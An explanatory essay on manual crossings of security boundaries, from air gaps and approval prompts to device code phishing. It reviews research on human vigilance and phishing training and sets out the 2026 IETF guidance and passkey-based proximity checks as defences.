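# When isolation leaves people to carry codes, files and approvals across a security boundary

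## Why isolated systems still depend on people

In computer security, isolation means limiting what can pass between a system and everything outside it, so that a fault or an attack on one side does not spread to the other. Isolation blocks automatic traffic well, but work still has to cross the boundary, and often a person carries it across by typing a code, plugging in a USB drive or pressing a button marked "approve". Anyone who designs or reviews such a system needs to know what that person can judge.

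An employee in a meeting room wants to open some files on an interactive whiteboard that has no keyboard. The board shows a web address and a short code. The employee opens the address on a phone, types the code, signs in and approves the board's access to the files, which then appear on the board. Kasselman, Fett and Skokan describe a case much like this one in *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, a 2026 guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The board and the phone have no direct connection, so the employee has to carry the code from one to the other, and neither device has a technical way to confirm the other's identity. The sign-in service can verify that the code is valid and that the employee signed in, but it receives no evidence that the employee was standing in front of the board.

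One benefit of this design, according to Kasselman and colleagues, is that employees never enter their passwords on a screen the whole office shares. The dependence on a person is also hard to remove. Microsoft considers this method, device code sign-in, high-risk and recommends blocking it wherever possible, but some of the meeting-room devices that run its Teams software need it when an organisation first registers them.

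### What isolation is for, and the forms it takes

A *boundary* is the line between an isolated system and everything outside it, where a rule limits what may pass. In the meeting room, the boundary runs around the employee's account. The whiteboard may be on the office network, but it cannot reach the files until an authorized person lets it in. Other boundaries surround a single program, a machine or a whole site. The rule usually keeps malicious software and strangers' commands out and sensitive data in. A *manual crossing* is a step in which a person moves a code, credential, file, command or approval over the boundary.

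The strictest common form of isolation is the *air gap*, the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) specifies that data crosses an air gap "only manually, under human control". In its example, a person carries a disk across a room from one computer to another. If the computers belong to different security domains, carrying the disk may also raise or lower the data's level of secrecy, and so can amount to a decision about its classification.

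Shirey's definition does not mention wireless links. In 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the companies that issue websites' security certificates agree on common rules, discussed whether a definition should. One proposed wording, which Josefowitz (2022) quoted in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, excludes wireless connections. Like Shirey's, it still relies on a person, because moving data "requires human intervention and a transfer device".

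Isolation matters especially to certificate issuers because they depend on signing keys that nobody else may use. An *offline signing device* holds such a key on hardware with no network connection. Someone brings it a document or a software release to sign and carries the signature back. The key stays on the device, but the device will sign whatever the carrier presents, so a well-protected key is little evidence that the document or release should have been signed.

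A *sandbox* is a looser form of isolation in which software runs with limited access to files, networks and accounts. Developers often run AI agents in sandboxes, and a person may have to give approval before an agent does something outside those limits.

A *secure research enclave* is a controlled environment where approved people analyse sensitive data, such as health records, and only checked results may leave. The problem of the human carrier arises constantly there, because analysts work inside and reviewers read what comes out. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a hardware subsystem with a similar name. It sits inside the company's chips, separate from the main processor, and Apple designed it to protect user data even after an attacker has compromised the core of the operating system. This subsystem exchanges data with the rest of the chip automatically, without analysts or reviewers,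 so it hardly has the problem of human carriers.

### Couriers and reviewers

People remain at these boundaries partly because isolation makes some automatic tasks manual. An air-gapped machine cannot fetch its own software updates, so administrators have to download and install them by hand, as TechTarget points out. If they neglect this, the machine falls out of date.

In other places, designers deliberately put a person at the boundary to exercise judgement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes human review in its glossary definition of a *logical perimeter*. A system's perimeter extends to everyone who receives its output without "a reliable human review by an appropriate authority", and the place where that review happens is commonly called an air gap. If the reviewer cannot really judge what is leaving, the review is not reliable, so by this definition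 the perimeter extends to everyone downstream and the system is less isolated than its network diagram suggests.

The administrator with the USB drive is mainly a courier, and the official who reads a document before release is a reviewer. Problems arise when designers treat someone as a courier but rely on that person to review what they carry. The employee who types in the code from the whiteboard probably sees it as a minor nuisance. But the sign-in service has no other way to check where the code came from, so by typing it the employee is vouching, without having been told so, that it came from the board in front of them.

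In security research, a *ceremony* is a security protocol together with whatever its designers left outside it, including people, speech and screens. *Towards a multidisciplinary framework for the design and analysis of security ceremonies*, a Royal Holloway thesis, traces this usage to Ellison. It argues that designers make assumptions about those outside parts, that the assumptions often fail once real users are involved, and that the finished system can then miss the protocol's security goals. Ellison's abstract, as it appears in Shostack + Friends' *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), makes the stronger claim that "some secure protocols imply ceremonies that cannot be made secure." If that is right, a security proof about the messages between two machines can be sound even when the person who carries one of those messages has no secure way to do it.

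### Five things people carry

What the carrier vouches for depends on what they are carrying. It may be the item's origin, its content, its destination or its purpose.

| Carried item | Typical crossing | What the carrier vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Copying digits from a screen to a phone | Origin: the code comes from the device I mean to connect |
| Credential | Giving a password or key to someone who needs access | Destination: the recipient is entitled to use it |
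| File | Taking an update in, or a result out, on a USB drive | Content: the file holds what its label says and nothing else |
| Command | Typing an instruction from a message or manual into a protected machine | Purpose: the command does what the instructions claim |
| Approval | Tapping "allow" on a phone | Purpose: this is the action I have in mind, and I want it to happen |

Many crossings add a second burden to the main one. With codes, the burden depends on which way the code travels. At the whiteboard, the code goes from an unfamiliar device to a trusted phone, so its origin matters. Kasselman and colleagues also describe a design application that sends six digits to the user's phone for the user to type back into the application. There the destination matters, because whoever receives the digits may be able to complete the sign-in. The destination also matters when a QR code moves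 a signed-in session from a computer to a phone, because the code works much like a key for whoever scans it.

Credentials such as passwords differ from sign-in codes mainly because they usually work until somebody changes them, while a code expires within minutes. Anyone who hands over a password is vouching for the conduct of the recipient, and of anyone the recipient passes it to, for as long as it works.

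A file carried into an isolated system may contain something harmful, and a file carried out may contain something secret. The carrier sees only a name, an icon and perhaps a page of text, which do not reliably show what else the file contains. With a command, the carrier can see every character but cannot tell what it will do without knowing the language. A reviewer therefore learns very little from confirming that the carrier could see the command.

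Approvals are the least tangible of the five, because the person carries only a decision. In some designs, a request can reach a phone when its owner has done nothing to prompt it. Kasselman and colleagues observe that such a request can arrive without showing who triggered it or why. The phone's owner then has to work this out from memory, guesswork or whatever message arrived just before.

### The vouching test

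*Social engineering* means deceiving or pressuring a person into an action that helps an attacker. A *social-engineering seam* is a manual crossing whose safety depends on a person's judgement of something they cannot check. Kasselman and colleagues describe the whiteboard type of sign-in in nearly these terms, saying that only the user's judgement protects the channel between the two devices and that the user has to "compensate for the absence of an authenticated channel".

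An isolated system has a weak point wherever the person carrying a code, file or approval across the boundary cannot check what they are vouching for. Checking means comparing the item with something an attacker does not control, such as a screen in the same room or a record the carrier already holds. Judging that a request looks normal is not enough, because an attacker will try to make it look normal.

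Someone at home who scans the QR code on a new television to connect it to a streaming service is vouching for the code's origin. They can check that origin because they started the setup themselves and can see the code on the television in front of them. Denniss (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Device Grant*, the standard for this kind of sign-in, recommends making the check explicit by having users confirm that they have the device. One suggestion is to show the code during sign-in and ask whether the device is currently displaying the same one. The user can therefore vouch for the code, but Denniss notes that a buyer also relies on the manufacturer being trustworthy, which they can't establish by looking at the screen.

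Someone renting a bicycle from a street rack also scans a QR code, then signs in and authorises payment, and the scheme releases the lock. The renter is again vouching for origin, in this case that the scheme put this code on this bicycle. But the bicycle has been standing on a public pavement, a printed code looks the same whoever stuck it there, and the renter has nothing to compare it with. The crossing therefore fails even for careful renters. It would help if the app showed the number of the bicycle it was about to unlock, so that the renter could compare it with a hard-to-alter number on the frame.

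The whiteboard passes the test only in the meeting room, where an employee looking at the board can easily check its code. The sign-in service will accept a valid code from anyone who types one in, wherever they read it. An employee who gets a code in a message has no board to check it against, and they type it into the provider's real page, which Microsoft warns can make misuse harder to recognise. The usual advice to check the web address doesn't help here, because the address is genuine. A reviewer therefore has to apply the test to every situation in which the system would accept the carried item, including those its designer didn't foresee.

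A pass shows only that a check is possible. Whether a busy person will carry it out depends on what they notice and how often a system interrupts them.

### Deceived carriers and colluding insiders

The carrier in all these cases is honest. Someone who knowingly helps an attacker presents a different problem, even though the two can leave identical traces, with the same account approving the same request at the same hour. Shirey's glossary separates them by intent. It defines an attack as an intentional act, and an insider attack as one by someone who uses authorised access in a way that the party who granted it did not approve. A deceived carrier does something the organisation would never have approved, but does not intend to evade its rules and did not start the attack.

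Kasselman and colleagues describe attackers who send many approval requests at an inconvenient time, hoping the user will accept one to make them stop. A user who gives in to this pressure may not believe anything false, but still does not share the attacker's aim. It makes sense to group these users with those who are deceived, because similar remedies help both: fewer requests, and a way to see where each one came from.

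Those remedies are nearly useless against a colluder. A clearer description of the pending action supplies the fact a deceived person was missing, which a colluder already knows. Organisations guard against collusion with vetting, limits on what any one account can reach, and rules that require two people to act together. Designers should say which problem a control is for, because a two-person rule can stop a lone colluder but may do nothing about deception if both approvers read the same false description on the same screen.

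## What people can be relied on to check

Checking takes carriers away from their real job, so anyone reviewing a boundary needs to know how much checking the system requires and how well people notice one bad item among many good ones.

### Listing the crossings

To find manual crossings, it is better to follow a piece of work from start to finish, such as a software update or a new employee's first week, than to start from a network diagram. The diagram shows where machines connect, and manual crossings often exist where they don't. The reviewer writes an entry for each point at which somebody types, carries, forwards or approves something. The example below comes from an imaginary company where team managers approve access to an isolated records system. All its figures are assumed.

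| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who carries it | A team manager, between other duties |
| What crosses, and what the carrier vouches for | An approval: this person needs this access |
| How often | 30 requests in a normal week, 80 when new staff start |
| Time pressure | The newcomer cannot work until the manager answers |
| Means of checking | A staff list that the requester cannot edit; looking someone up takes two minutes |
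| What happens if the manager is slow or refuses | The newcomer borrows a colleague's login |

The last row often reveals another crossing. Here, one colleague gives another a password, a crossing that no policy mentions and that needs its own entry.

To judge whether the workload is manageable, the reviewer can multiply the number of requests by the time a proper check takes. In the busy week, 80 requests at two minutes each take the manager two hours and 40 minutes, on top of other work. The busy week matters more than the average one because an attacker can choose when to act. The reviewer should also add up each person's workload across all systems, since the same manager may be answering requests from several others.

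Response times are an easy way to test whether people are doing a check. If looking at the staff list takes two minutes and the manager typically approves a request within ten seconds of opening it, the manager is not looking at the list.

### When checking costs too much

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) describe the limit on this kind of effort as a budget. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. The decision depended heavily on how much of a burden compliance was to the employee and how the employee benefited. People complied up to a point and then complied less, so the researchers advise organisations to use the budget where compliance matters most. Seventeen interviews cannot establish how large anyone's budget is. The idea is still useful to a reviewer because it implies that a new approval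 step draws on the same patience as every password rule and training course already in place.

Employees who lose patience with security procedures may still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews of about 50 minutes each with 118 employees of one multinational company. Of these, 108 said they took steps to protect the information they handled. But 47 described security procedures that slowed their work, and 38 said that slow IT support sometimes forced them to find their own solutions. Thirteen mentioned people using colleagues' accounts. One described a new team member who waited about four months for his own access, used other people's logins in the meantime, and was due to leave shortly after he received it.

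The researchers call the unofficial procedures that security-minded employees invent when they think they cannot follow the official ones "shadow security". One employee copied files using an unencrypted USB drive and then deleted them from it, which felt responsible and was quicker than the approved method. The participants came from one company and had answered an invitation in its newsletter, so the counts are not estimates of how common such habits are elsewhere. The counts may be too low even for that company, because the interviewers did not encourage people to report infractions.

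In the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, 29 employees said that managers controlled access to data, but the three managers who took part said they had received no security training. An untrained approver may not know that vouching is part of the job.

*Comply or die is dead*, which drew on 126 interviews and a survey of 1,256 employees, also found that people broke rules mainly because the rules conflicted with productive work. The conflict is sharpest where delay can harm someone. Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) interviewed and observed hospital staff for *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, in which they argued for shadowing clinicians as they work. According to The Register (2016), the researchers spoke to hundreds of medical workers, technology chiefs and 19 security specialists. The researchers concluded that workarounds "are the norm, rather than the exception"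 and that staff often teach them to colleagues as correct practice.

This research is qualitative and gives no rate that a designer could reuse. Its main lesson is that a reviewer has to watch people work, and has to be able to promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering honestly. A list of crossings compiled from policy documents will include some that nobody makes and omit others that happen every day, and someone who learned a workaround as correct practice will not report it as a workaround.

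Workarounds also help attackers indirectly. A stranger's request for a login hardly stands out when colleagues lend each other theirs every week, and Kirlappos and colleagues note that widespread rule-breaking makes signs of an attack harder to detect. They recommend measuring how a security measure affects people's work after it is introduced, and continuing to do so. If staff don't complain, they may only have found a way around the measure.

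### Why people miss rare threats

Even staff who have time for a check and make it every time may miss a bad item, because they rarely see one.

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how well volunteers found targets in cluttered images when the targets were common and when they were rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images held one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe described two later experiments, one with luggage X-rays and one with mammograms, in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets using data from players of an airport-screening game, as the Association for Psychological Science recounts in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

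| Who searched, and for what | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, Wolfe's 2005 experiment | 7% (target in 50% of images) | 30% (1%) |
| Volunteers, guns and knives in luggage | about 20% (50%) | about 40% (2%) |
| Radiologists, breast cancers | 12% (50%) | 30% (normal clinic workload) |
| Game players, illegal items in luggage | 8% (items shown over 1% of the time) | 73% (under 0.15%) |

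The radiology result is the most persuasive because the searchers were professionals doing their own job. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 cases, half of them cancers, into the workload of a Boston screening service at a rate of one or two a week. A group of radiologists also read all 100 in a single session. The miss rate in the clinic was more than twice as high as in that session. The game's figures are more extreme but harder to interpret, since its rare and common items were different objects and some may have been harder to see.

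Psychologists separate two possible causes of such misses. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the *criterion* is how much evidence they demand before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion became much stricter, by 1.8 on a standardised scale where 0.8 conventionally counts as large, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that 1.8 is too high. People can still recognise a rare target, but there is little doubt that they become more reluctant to report it.

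Boredom may explain a good deal of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed searches by 60 people and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the tendency to miss rare targets. If other researchers confirm this, shorter checking sessions might help more than telling people to be careful.

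It is less clear how far this applies to checking requests. An approver reads one item and classifies it, rather than scanning a cluttered picture. In classification experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people who were told after each answer whether they were right became reluctant to report the rare category. Without feedback, people sometimes counted more items as belonging to it. In one face-matching task, which resembles an identity check, the rare-target effect appeared only with feedback.

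Approvers rarely learn quickly that they have let an attack through, so laboratory miss rates may overstate how often they miss attacks. They hear at once from colleagues whose legitimate requests they have blocked, and those complaints probably push them towards approving more. The most direct evidence is limited to an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock with only 33 students, described by the security company Kaspersky. Malicious messages made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails the students handled, and they found attacks harder to spot when they were rarer. A designer can reasonably expect rarity to make checking worse, but should not use 30% or 40% as the expected miss rate in a risk assessment.

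In all of these experiments, too, there was something to find, such as a gun that a screener could see by looking in the right place. At a crossing that fails the vouching test, a person who pays perfect attention may still achieve nothing.

Few of the remedies tried for missed rare targets have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, though they also produced more false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered 50 known targets with feedback among 250 ordinary images. People then found more of the real targets, without more false alarms. In a later experiment the benefit depended on how often the known targets matched the real one, so if an organisation sends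 its approvers test requests, they should improve mainly at spotting attacks like the tests.

Becker and colleagues also review remedies that designers of approval screens might consider. Making people wait before answering did not remove the effect, so a countdown on an "approve" button may not remove it either. Adding a second checker reduced the effect in one study but not in another.

### How much training helps

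Most organisations try to improve checking by training their staff. The best evidence on whether this works comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or give up a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails. The health system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in four groups saw a training page whenever they clicked a simulated phishing link, while the fifth, the control group, saw only an error message.

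Across the ten emails, the trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The wording of the email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked in an email about a suspended account, compared with 31% in one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once. People who had just completed the annual security course failed about as often as people who had taken it long before.

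Earlier studies found larger benefits from training, and Ho and colleagues convincingly explain why. Many of those studies took place in laboratories, where volunteers had agreed to spend time learning; in one, they trained for 15 minutes. At UC San Diego Health, employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Some workplace studies had also tracked click rates over time without an untrained group for comparison. Because one email can attract 15 times as many clicks as another, a fall in click rates in those studies may reflect easier emails at the end of the programme rather than learning.

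Laboratory tests can also overstate how well people detect phishing, because they give participants help that a real inbox does not. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* lists several examples from its own design: half the emails were phishing, the participants knew what the research was about, and nobody hurried them.

Randomised trials in other workplaces support the pessimistic reading. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 corporate employees, in which those who received training failed more often than those who did not. They also cite a smaller trial by Caputo and colleagues that found no significant difference.

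Some evidence does favour training. Employees who completed an interactive exercise at UC San Diego Health had about 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who saw one and did not finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but those who completed a static page showed no such advantage, which suggests the exercise itself helped. The trial also counted only clicks, at a single healthcare organisation. It did not measure whether training led people to report suspicious messages sooner, which could be useful even if the click rate hardly changed.

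For manual crossings, training seems most promising where a check exists but people don't know they are supposed to make it. The employee in the meeting room can follow an instruction such as "Only type a code that you can see on the board in front of you." The UC San Diego trial did not test instructions this narrow, so their benefit is plausible but unproven. The case for general advice to be vigilant is much weaker.

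### Fewer requests, fewer false alarms

Reducing the number of requests that reach a person may achieve more than trying to make the person better at checking them. Suppose, for example, that a checker receives 1,000 requests a week, one of them malicious, and catches 90% of malicious requests but wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, and generous to the checker.

A checker who wrongly stops 5% of 999 harmless requests a week raises about 50 false alarms and catches an average of 0.9 malicious requests. If automatic rules settle 95% of the harmless requests before anyone sees them, about 50 remain, and the checker wrongly stops 5% of those, or about 2.5 a week.

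| Assumed weekly figures | Checker sees everything | Rules settle 95% of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the checker sees | 1,000 | about 51 |
| False alarms | about 50 | about 2.5 |
| Malicious requests caught, on average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of stopped requests that are malicious | under 2% | about 26% |
| Checking time, at two minutes a request | 33 hours | under 2 hours |

The middle column would probably not last. Almost every time the checker stops something, a colleague suffers a delay for no reason, and the checker has every incentive to become more lenient. Signal detection theory, the source of the terms sensitivity and criterion, gives a rough idea of the cost. It measures sensitivity as

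*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For this checker, *d′* is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. If the checker's ability stays the same but the criterion shifts until only 0.5% of harmless requests are stopped, the catch rate falls to about 64%. False alarms drop from 50 a week to five, so everyone who sends requests notices an improvement. The additional attacks that get through may go unnoticed for months.

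Filtering reduces that pressure and also makes malicious requests less rare, at about one in 51 of the requests the checker sees instead of one in 1,000. The game players missed 73% of illegal items when the rate was in a range that includes one in 1,000, so the assumed 90% catch rate is more plausible after filtering than before it.

All of this depends on the rules not passing the malicious request. If they pass it with probability *p*, the average number caught falls to 0.9 × (1 − *p*). With *p* at one half, the checker has few requests to review but catches 0.45 malicious requests a week and misses more than before.

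Rules that let through whatever looks routine are likely to break this condition, because an attacker can make a request look routine. Safer rules rely on facts the requester cannot set, such as whether the recipient is on a list only an administrator can change, or on limits to the harm an action could do. An organisation can test its rules by adding simulated malicious requests before the filter and counting how many reach the checker. Adding them after the filter would test only the checker.

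## Carrying sign-in codes and resetting passwords

Device code sign-in, the method used for the meeting-room whiteboard, supplies very few facts that an attacker cannot set, and attackers have exploited this since at least 2024. Organisations that respond by making sign-in stricter come to depend more on help-desk password resets, which also rely on people to carry information across the security boundary.

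### How device code sign-in works

Denniss, Bradley and colleagues (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant*, standardised the method for televisions, printers and other devices that lack a browser or a convenient way to type. It has six steps:

1. The device sends the sign-in service a request for access.
2. The service returns two codes. The short *user code* is for a person to read. The much longer *device code* stays inside the device, which needs it to collect the result.
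3. The device displays the user code and a web address.
4. The person opens the address on a phone or computer, signs in, enters the user code and approves or declines the request.
5. Meanwhile the device checks with the service every few seconds to see whether the person has finished.
6. After an approval, the service sends the device an *access token*, a digital pass that lets its holder use the account without the password. It may add a *refresh token*, which the device can exchange for new access tokens as the old ones expire.

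The device never handles the password and needs only an outgoing connection, so the method works on restricted networks where little else does.

The user code is short but hard to guess. The standard's example has eight characters drawn from 20 consonants, which gives 20⁸, or about 26 billion, possible codes. If the service allows five attempts before a code expires, a guesser has about one chance in five billion. A correct guess would gain the guesser little anyway, since it would connect somebody else's device to the guesser's own account. But making codes hard to guess does not protect an account owner who willingly types in a valid one.

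### Why a genuine page is not enough

The person in step 4 has to prove their identity, but the device in step 1 usually doesn't. Denniss and colleagues point out that information about the approving person's browser and session may have no bearing on whether the other device is trustworthy.

Suppose an attacker's computer made the request in step 1, and an employee types in the code from a message. The employee enters the right password and completes *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity such as a prompt on a phone. The service has correctly verified that the account's owner is present and has approved the request. It then sends the token to the attacker's computer, because that device made the request.

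IMDA's *AI-Enabled Device Code Phishing Campaign* (2026), an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, contrasts device code phishing with conventional phishing, which steals passwords or delivers malicious software. In device code phishing, the attacker doesn't need the password. Taiwo and Dubree (2026), in *The New Hotness in Phishing*, note that the web address and the multi-factor prompts are both genuine, so "from the user's perspective, nothing is wrong."

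The approval page can show the name of the device or application asking for access. The 2019 standard recommends this so that users can notice a program posing as a piece of hardware. But the name is weak evidence. According to the same standard, these devices generally cannot keep their credentials secret, because anyone who owns one can extract them. An attacker's program may therefore be able to pose as a product the employee knows.

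The standard had already described this risk in a short passage on "remote phishing", in which an attacker starts the process on their own device and sends somebody the code. Its main remedy was to have users confirm that they had the device being signed in, which someone setting up a new television can do.

### Attacks since 2024

In February 2025, Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) described attacks that seemed to have been going on since August 2024. Microsoft suspected, with medium confidence, that the group responsible, which it calls Storm-2372, was linked to Russia. H-ISAC (2025), a health-sector organisation that circulates security warnings, lists the group's targets as government, charities and other non-governmental organisations, defence, telecommunications, health, education, energy and IT, across four regions.

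Microsoft found no flaw in its own software that made the attacks possible. The attackers used the sign-in method as its designers intended, so defenders can't simply install an update that fixes a flaw.

By April 2026 other attackers had automated much of the work. Microsoft found that they had compromised many accounts but concentrated on a few valuable ones, such as those of executives and people in financial roles. An organisation that finds a compromised account with no sign of misuse therefore can't conclude that the attack failed. The attacker may have looked at the account and moved on, or may not have looked at it yet.

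Criminals could also buy the method as a service. Okta's *Device code phishing* describes one such service, EvilTokens, which gave unskilled attackers what they needed. It also reports signs that some experienced groups had switched from other kinds of phishing to device codes. *Unmasking EvilTokens* (Microsoft, September 2026) announced that Microsoft and its partners had disrupted the service. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Microsoft's investigation with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase led to arrests.

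Estimates of how fast device code phishing grew vary widely by source. Microsoft reported only early signs of it in the first quarter of 2026 and considered it smaller than established email threats such as fraudulent business correspondence, which accounted for about 10.7 million attacks that quarter. Yet in late April, Barracuda's *The EvilTokens phishing kit is driving the surge* (2026) reported more than 7 million device code attacks in four weeks. Okta cites a fifteenfold increase since the start of the year, which the security company Push Security measured among attacks on Microsoft 365 users.

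Some of the difference may be real growth in April. But a fifteenfold increase can start from a very low base, and Barracuda's count includes attacks whether or not they succeeded. Both companies also sell protection against attacks like these. It is safe to say that the method went from unusual to common during the first half of 2026, but any figure for the increase is much less certain.

Counts of victims are more useful to a defender. Ticong (2026) reported in September that Microsoft had attributed more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at 10,000 organisations to EvilTokens (*EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes*). The newest figures come from the security company Huntress, which found that attackers had registered 468 devices of their own at 305 organisations (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations*). KBY Technologies'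 *Device Code Phishing* adds that the devices were attached to 326 accounts and that Huntress counted them in November alone. So the method was still working two months after the EvilTokens disruption.

Microsoft's figures come to 1.2 compromised accounts per organisation, and Huntress's to 1.07. A typical victim organisation may never have seen a case before its own. Its staff get almost no practice at recognising one, so relying on them to do so is a poor idea.

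### The 2026 guidance

The Internet Engineering Task Force published its guide to these sign-ins in August 2026, seven years after the original standard. Kasselman and colleagues think users are poorly equipped to be the only protection for the link between the two devices, since most are not security specialists and do not know how the systems work. They therefore advise designers to rely less on the user's decision, give the user better information for any decision that remains, and make it possible to recover from a wrong one.

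Under the guide's formal requirements, anyone building such a sign-in must first weigh the risk of these attacks against the benefit to users, and must then choose protections that address the risks found. They should include a check that the two devices are close together, if possible, and should avoid this kind of sign-in if they cannot reduce the risk enough. In internet standards, "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, so the last point falls short of a ban. The guide gives firmer advice on device codes, which are to be avoided where the account gives access to anything sensitive, valuable or critical to the business. Read strictly, that rules out device codes for most corporate email.

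#### Relying less on the user

A *proximity check* tests whether the device that displays the code is near the device that approves it. This is the most valuable protection for the whiteboard, because an attacker who emails codes is almost never in the room. Several methods exist, and they differ considerably in strength.

A cable between the devices is good evidence that they are close together. But it needs the right ports, which some organisations block for security reasons, and plugging in an unknown device also creates risks. Short-range radio, such as Bluetooth, avoids the cable but can be awkward to set up. The sign-in service can instead compare the two devices' network addresses, but this fails in the common case where the television uses the home Wi-Fi and the phone uses a mobile network. Comparing locations can fail near a border, where a lookup may place two neighbouring devices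 in different countries.

The sign-in service cannot measure distance, so it has to rely on data from other systems. Kasselman and colleagues warn that attackers can fake a network address or a position. Proximity checks that use either can therefore make attacks harder, but can't be relied on to prevent them.

Another way to rely less on the user is to accept requests only from *trusted devices*, such as whiteboards that an administrator has registered in advance. An attacker without a trusted device cannot start the process, and so has no code to send. The protection fails if the attacker gains control of a registered device, or if the service recognises devices by a name or type that software can imitate. A chip that proves the device's identity cryptographically largely prevents such imitation. Limiting requests to a company network offers similar protection, but is rarely practical for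 consumer services, which do not control their customers' networks.

#### Informing the user better

An approval screen should make clear who started the request, why, and what will happen if the user agrees. Kasselman and colleagues give an example of a screen that mentions a digital whiteboard in the user's city-centre office and tells anyone not trying to open files there to decline. They also want declining to be the default option, or at least as prominent as approving.

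They consider better screens unlikely to be sufficient on their own, partly because a screen is only as reliable as the information behind it. If an administrator recorded the whiteboard's location in the service, the employee can compare the location in the message with the room. But if the location or device name came with the request, an attacker may have supplied it, and a clearer screen would then make the deception more convincing.

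User education has a similar limit. The guide cites research that found it effective against phishing, although the effect in the UC San Diego trial was tiny. The guide also says that even well-trained users can be practically unable to tell a careful attack from a normal sign-in. The most useful advice is therefore narrow. WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, advises people to check which application is asking, which account is involved and whether they started the action themselves. Users can answer only the last of these without relying on what the screen shows.

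#### Limiting the damage

Some protections are designed on the assumption that a user will eventually approve the wrong device. *Limited permissions* restrict what a token issued through a device code can do. A whiteboard, for instance, needs to open files but not to send email or change account settings. These limits reduce the harm from a mistaken approval but don't prevent the approval itself.

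*Short-lived codes* give an attacker less time. The example code in the 2019 standard lasts 30 minutes, while the codes in Microsoft's account of the April 2026 campaigns lasted 15. A much shorter limit would inconvenience people who have to find a phone, sign in and type. The 15-minute limit did not stop the automated campaigns, and Denniss and colleagues had already cautioned that expiry does not help against an attacker who deals with the victim in real time and can supply a fresh code.

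Short-lived access tokens have a comparable weakness, because an attacker who also receives a refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens. Making refresh tokens expire deals with this, but honest users then have to approve their devices more often, which makes an unexpected approval request look more normal.

The guide lists 17 protections in all. Several of the others are worth adding to a system that has to keep device codes.

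| Protection | How it helps | Limit stated in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| One-time codes | One code cannot admit devices to many people's accounts | An interrupted user has to start again; hard to enforce in very large systems |
| Rate limits | They slow attacks that need many codes | Little effect on a few well-aimed requests |
| Message filtering | It blocks messages carrying codes before anyone reads them | Some such messages are legitimate; attackers can use several channels |
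| Sign-in on the device before it can request a code | A stranger cannot start the process | A device capable of secure sign-in may not need a code at all |
| Extra confirmation code sent to the user's phone | Someone who started nothing receives a puzzling code | One more step to get right; attackers can prepare the user for it |
| Tokens locked to one device | A thief cannot move or easily sell them | No help if the attacker controls that device |

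### Why passkeys with a Bluetooth check are preferred

Most of these protections improve a method that still leaves the central question to the user. Kasselman and colleagues prefer to replace that method where the equipment allows, and they compare three options.

The guide ranks device codes last and recommends them only when the alternatives are impossible and other protections are in place. Their main advantage is that they work on almost anything with a screen. The next option is CIBA, a standard in which the sign-in service sends a request directly to the user's registered phone. Nobody has to copy a code, but an attacker who knows or guesses the user's identifier can still trigger requests and hope the user approves one.

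The preferred option is a passkey on the user's phone. A *passkey* uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key remains under the user's control, and the pair works only with the website it was created for, so a fake website cannot collect anything reusable. When someone uses a phone to sign in on another device for the first time, the process has an additional check:

1. The other device displays a QR code, which the user scans with the phone.
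2. The phone broadcasts an encrypted Bluetooth message containing the information needed to set up a shared connection.
3. The other device picks up the broadcast, and the two connect through an online service.
4. The phone uses the passkey to complete the sign-in.

An attacker can still copy the QR code and send it to someone in another city. But when that person scans it, the sign-in fails because the attacker's computer is too far away to receive the Bluetooth message. The user therefore no longer has to judge where the code came from. In terms of the vouching test, the system now makes the comparison that the carrier could not make.

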